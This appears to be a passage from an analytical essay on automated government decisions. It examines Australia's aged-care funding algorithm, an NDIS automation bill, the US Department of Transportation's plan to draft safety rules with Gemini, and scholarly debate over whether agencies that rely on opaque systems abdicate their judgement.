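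A public body can exercise judgement when it approves a system as well as when it decides a case, so full automation is not always abdication. A tax office that has tested a program thoroughly, monitors its results and can correct them may be using its judgement well even if no official reviews ordinary returns. Abdication is clearest when a body fails both the inquiry and departure tests, because it has then judged neither the system nor the case.

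### Australia's aged-care tool

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for care that helps older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm assigns a funding level. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and being placed one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

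Internal papers later released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that, just before the programme began in November 2025, it told assessment organisations that assessors must accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. Assessors could override it only to recommend certain other services, such as end-of-life or residential care. The software still let them record a forbidden override if they gave a reason, but the department planned to monitor overrides and contact organisations that misused them.

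The department can reasonably argue that it had lawful authority. The Aged Care Act requires officials to follow criteria in the rules, and the department said those criteria allowed no other funding level. If so, assessors weren't fettering their discretion, because they had none. But an official had noted in an internal email that the rules set out only the first two layers of the algorithm, not the third, which is a set of equations for factors that make a person's needs more complex. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated and concluded that the department may still not understand key parts of the legal framework it created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

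Assessors could not choose the funding level, so the department's own judgement about the algorithm matters more. The department prepared an answer for staff who asked how they could know the result would be correct, citing data from more than 22,000 assessments. The large sample size doesn't show that the algorithm assigns people the right level of care.

The consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed those data for the department. It mainly considered whether they were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside funding assessments, not one that set funding directly. It said judging whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside its task, and advised the department to do further validation. The data were also thin in places, with fewer than 3% of the people assessed completing the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not meet the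 criteria for taking them.

The department told the Ombudsman that it had also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Hindustan Times article adds that no public evidence shows whether the assessments predict the services people need to do well. The department's inquiries apparently did not cover the most important question, which was whether the final system was accurate enough to make decisions that no one could correct.

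The tool clearly fails the departure test, because assessors can't change the funding level it produces, even if they think that level is dangerous. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm relies on assessors' input and doesn't replace it. That input is limited to answering the tool's questions. Applicants have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. If the reviewer has to apply the same criteria, she can correct a wrong answer on the form but probably can't change a bad result that correct answers produced.

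An official wrote in the same internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency it was a "technological black box". The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after the launch, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. Such a family needs to know which answers produced the result.

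The department was also poor at detecting failures. The Ombudsman found that it made too little use of complaints to find faults. It also had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. iTnews reports that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by July 2026, but errors that nobody challenged would not appear in that figure.

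Nobody knows how often the tool gets funding wrong. The Ombudsman did not test its clinical accuracy, so it might be more accurate than assessors who could override it. But by the tests above, the department abdicated its responsibility whatever the tool's error rate, because it made the results binding without showing that they were reliable and took away the assessors' power to correct them.

Funding is limited, and the department says the algorithm gives people with similar needs the same amount. This consistency is its best defence, because assessors who could raise any result might do so for applicants they liked or those who complained most. Limiting when officials can override the algorithm would reduce this risk. The Ombudsman recommended letting them replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department could require reasons for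 each override and have a second clinician check a sample.

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, championed a bill to restore the override (HelloCare, 2026). The Senate passed it, but in July it was still waiting for a vote in the lower house, and it had not changed the law by 26 October, when the Ombudsman published his findings. A Senate committee has since called for the same change, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government has instead promised a way to have exceptional cases reviewed from January 2027, and an independent review of the system that should report in the first half of that year.

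### Letting a computer form a "state of mind"

A second Australian bill, from 2026, would allow much broader automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for about 775,000 people with disabilities. Computers could make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The government wanted parliament to pass the bill by the end of June 2026, but iTnews was still describing it as a bill in July.

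The wording looks like a response to *Pintarich*. If a valid decision needs a mental process and a computer has none, parliament can still legislate that the computer's output counts as a decision. The scheme would then pass the lawful-authority test, and a statute can also override the common-law rule against fettering. But the other four tests would still matter, because giving a program's output the legal effect of a judgement doesn't make the program account for something its designers left out.

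Suppose the law lets an official fund a support she considers "reasonable" for a particular family. A fixed-rule program might approve up to 68 hours of therapy a year and refuse anything more. Its designers exercised some judgement when they chose 68, but nobody has considered a child who briefly needs 90 hours after an operation. A language model could take the operation into account, but the agency would need to know how reliably it did so.

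Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, says that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review and that the bill needs much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful ones. Weaker review would make the reasons and detection tests harder to pass, because agencies learn about faults partly through claimants' challenges. HeadTopics' *Australia's Human Rights Commission Raises Concerns Over Labor's Disability Laws* reports that, among the Commission's concerns, people would have very few ways to challenge decisions under the minister's sweeping new powers, which include cutting funding across whole groups. If a minister sets a general limit under those powers and a computer applies it, there may be no point at which anyone considers whether it suits a particular person.

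New Zealand chose a narrower approach in a welfare bill that parliament passed in May 2026. The government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) says that automation will make only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. This would avoid most of the fettering problem, although officials still have to decide which decisions are straightforward. For example, whether someone lives with a partner can look like a yes-or-no question, but it is harder to answer when a couple is separating.

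### Drafting safety rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, one attendee recalled. Gemini produced something like a proposed rule, but one employee said the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. Current models would probably do better. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished, according to a staff member.

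The department argued that Gemini would speed up rulemaking. Writing or revising a complex rule can take months or years. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write a draft rule.

Drafting a safety rule faster can save lives, but a mistake made in haste can cause more deaths than the earlier finish prevents. If a new braking rule would prevent 50 deaths a year, finishing it 18 months earlier would save 75 people. But if haste led to a mistake that caused ten deaths a year, and the department took eight years to correct it, 80 people would die. Faster drafting also removes only part of the delay, because the department usually has to invite public comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones.

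The plan easily passes the lawful-authority test if officials still decide what each rule should require. An agency needs no special permission to use a drafting tool, just as it needs none to ask a junior lawyer for a first draft. The agency also keeps the power to depart from the output, since its staff can change every word. They have far more control than the aged-care assessors.

Reviewers also need enough time to check automated drafts. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* argues that the amount of text an agency generates should depend on how much its staff can properly review. Suppose each draft contains 200 claims about facts, statutes and court cases, and a lawyer needs half an hour to check each claim. Ten lawyers working 40 hours a week could check four drafts a week. If Gemini produced 20 drafts a week, they could check only a fifth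 of the claims. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

Some claims are also much harder to check than others. A lawyer can check a rule against one judgment by reading it, but to confirm that the rule is consistent with all relevant judgments, she would have to repeat the research. *Some First Principles* advises agencies not to use a language model when checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the original work.

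Federal courts require an agency to explain a rule with reasons that fit the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the department's withdrawal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts. The department had doubted that automatic belts would do much good, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Even if no official had thought about airbags, a language model could have written fluent paragraphs on why they were unsuitable, and a court might not have been able to tell. The department gives its reasons in the text that introduces its rules, and the presenter reportedly called most of that text "word salad".

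Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. *Some First Principles* also compares language models to junior staff, but draws a more favourable conclusion because managers already know how to supervise inexperienced people. Supervision is the weak point in the plan ProPublica describes. According to meeting notes, Zerzan said the department didn't need "even a very good rule" and wanted rules that were "good enough". One employee thought staff would become proofreaders. Neither Zerzan nor the department responded to ProPublica's questions.

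Public comments and lawsuits might expose some mistakes, but people are less likely to notice a safety requirement that a draft leaves out. Drafting with Gemini would become abdication if officials let the draft determine what a safety rule requires and then approved it without enough time or expertise to disagree.

### Calo and Citron's case, and a reply

Most legal criticism of automated government is about restoring protections, such as notice and hearings, that people lose when software replaces officials. Calo and Citron make a deeper argument, which concerns why agencies have power in the first place:

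1. The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, not to agencies.
2. Congress may hand some of its authority to agencies because they have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world.
3. Agencies are adopting systems that their officials don't understand and can't adapt.
4. An agency that relies on such a system lacks the expertise and flexibility that justified its power.
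5. Its claim to that power is therefore weaker, even if it gives people better notices and hearings.

They distinguish this from the older worry about private contractors. A contractor may be wasteful or hard to supervise, but she can still know the subject, explain a decision and respond to an unusual case. An agency that replaces its nurses with a program nobody understands may have no expert left in the process.

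The third step is the weakest. Calo and Citron's examples come mostly from lawsuits against state agencies, which they accept may be the worst cases, although they could also be a small part of a larger problem. They also accept that officials could become experts in their own systems. Officials without computers often lack flexibility too. A caseworker who must follow a 900-page manual can't adapt it, and may not know why many of its rules exist. Language models have also weakened the claim that software can't respond to unusual facts, though this helps an agency little if it can't tell a good response from a bad one.

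Coglianese and Lai reply that automation can make government more accountable, because people have to give a machine-learning system an explicit objective. Suppose an agency tells its caseworkers to be "firm but fair". Each caseworker will weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments differently, and nobody can see how. A model's designers have to put a number on that tradeoff. If they treat a wrongful refusal as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, legislators and claimants can argue about whether five is right.

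An explicit numerical objective is an advantage only if the agency chooses the number and publishes it. If a supplier chooses it, or the agency keeps it secret, only the programmers know what the system is for. An explicit objective also covers only what people can measure. Even if the designers of the Arkansas home-care system had stated its goal clearly, officials might still have been unable to explain why an amputee lost hours of care.

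Choosing a good objective also takes the expertise that Calo and Citron want agencies to keep. Both sides would therefore object to an agency that can't say what its system is meant to achieve. They still disagree about a system that has a published objective and well-tested accuracy but produces individual results nobody can explain. Coglianese and Lai's view is more convincing for sorting letters, because the sender of a misdirected letter has little use for reasons. But someone who loses home care help with eating needs to be able to show that the system got her case wrong, so Calo and Citron's view is more convincing there.

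### When keeping people is the failure

If an agency can fail in its duty by trusting software too much, it might also fail by keeping a human process that it knows is worse. Suppose its caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of eligible claimants, and a randomised trial on its own claims finds that a new system wrongly refuses 5%, with no more wrongful payments and equally good appeals. If 100,000 eligible people apply each year, keeping the caseworkers means wrongly refusing 3,000 more people a year. An agency that does so only out of habit isn't exercising much judgement either.

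Courts have occasionally found it unlawful to keep a process with a known fault. In *Johnson* (2020), England's Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to fix a fault in Universal Credit was irrational. The fault affected claimants who were paid monthly. If their payday fell on a weekend or holiday and their employer paid early, the system could count two months' wages in one month and none in the next, so their benefits swung up and down. The federal court order against Missouri's understaffed food-stamp agency dealt with a human process, and officials couldn't excuse its failures by pointing out that people ran it.

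Neither court ordered an agency to automate, and the duty to fix a bad process doesn't require an agency to use software. If better training would also cut wrongful refusals from 8% to 5%, the agency could train its caseworkers instead. It may have good reasons to wait, for example if the trial lasted only three months or if dismissing staff would leave nobody to take over in an emergency. A system that would fail any of the five tests isn't a lawful and responsible alternative, even if its average error rate is lower.

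The converse claim is therefore right in a limited form. A public body that makes serious decisions should measure how often its staff get them wrong, and if it could lawfully use something better, it should have a reason for keeping them. Otherwise it fails the inquiry test, as does an agency that never checks its software. Australia's health department is right that human assessors are inconsistent, but it needs error rates for both the assessors and the algorithm before it can claim that binding results are an improvement. Amsterdam had good reason to drop its model, but it won't have shown that the process it went back to is good enough until it publishes its report on caseworkers' biases.
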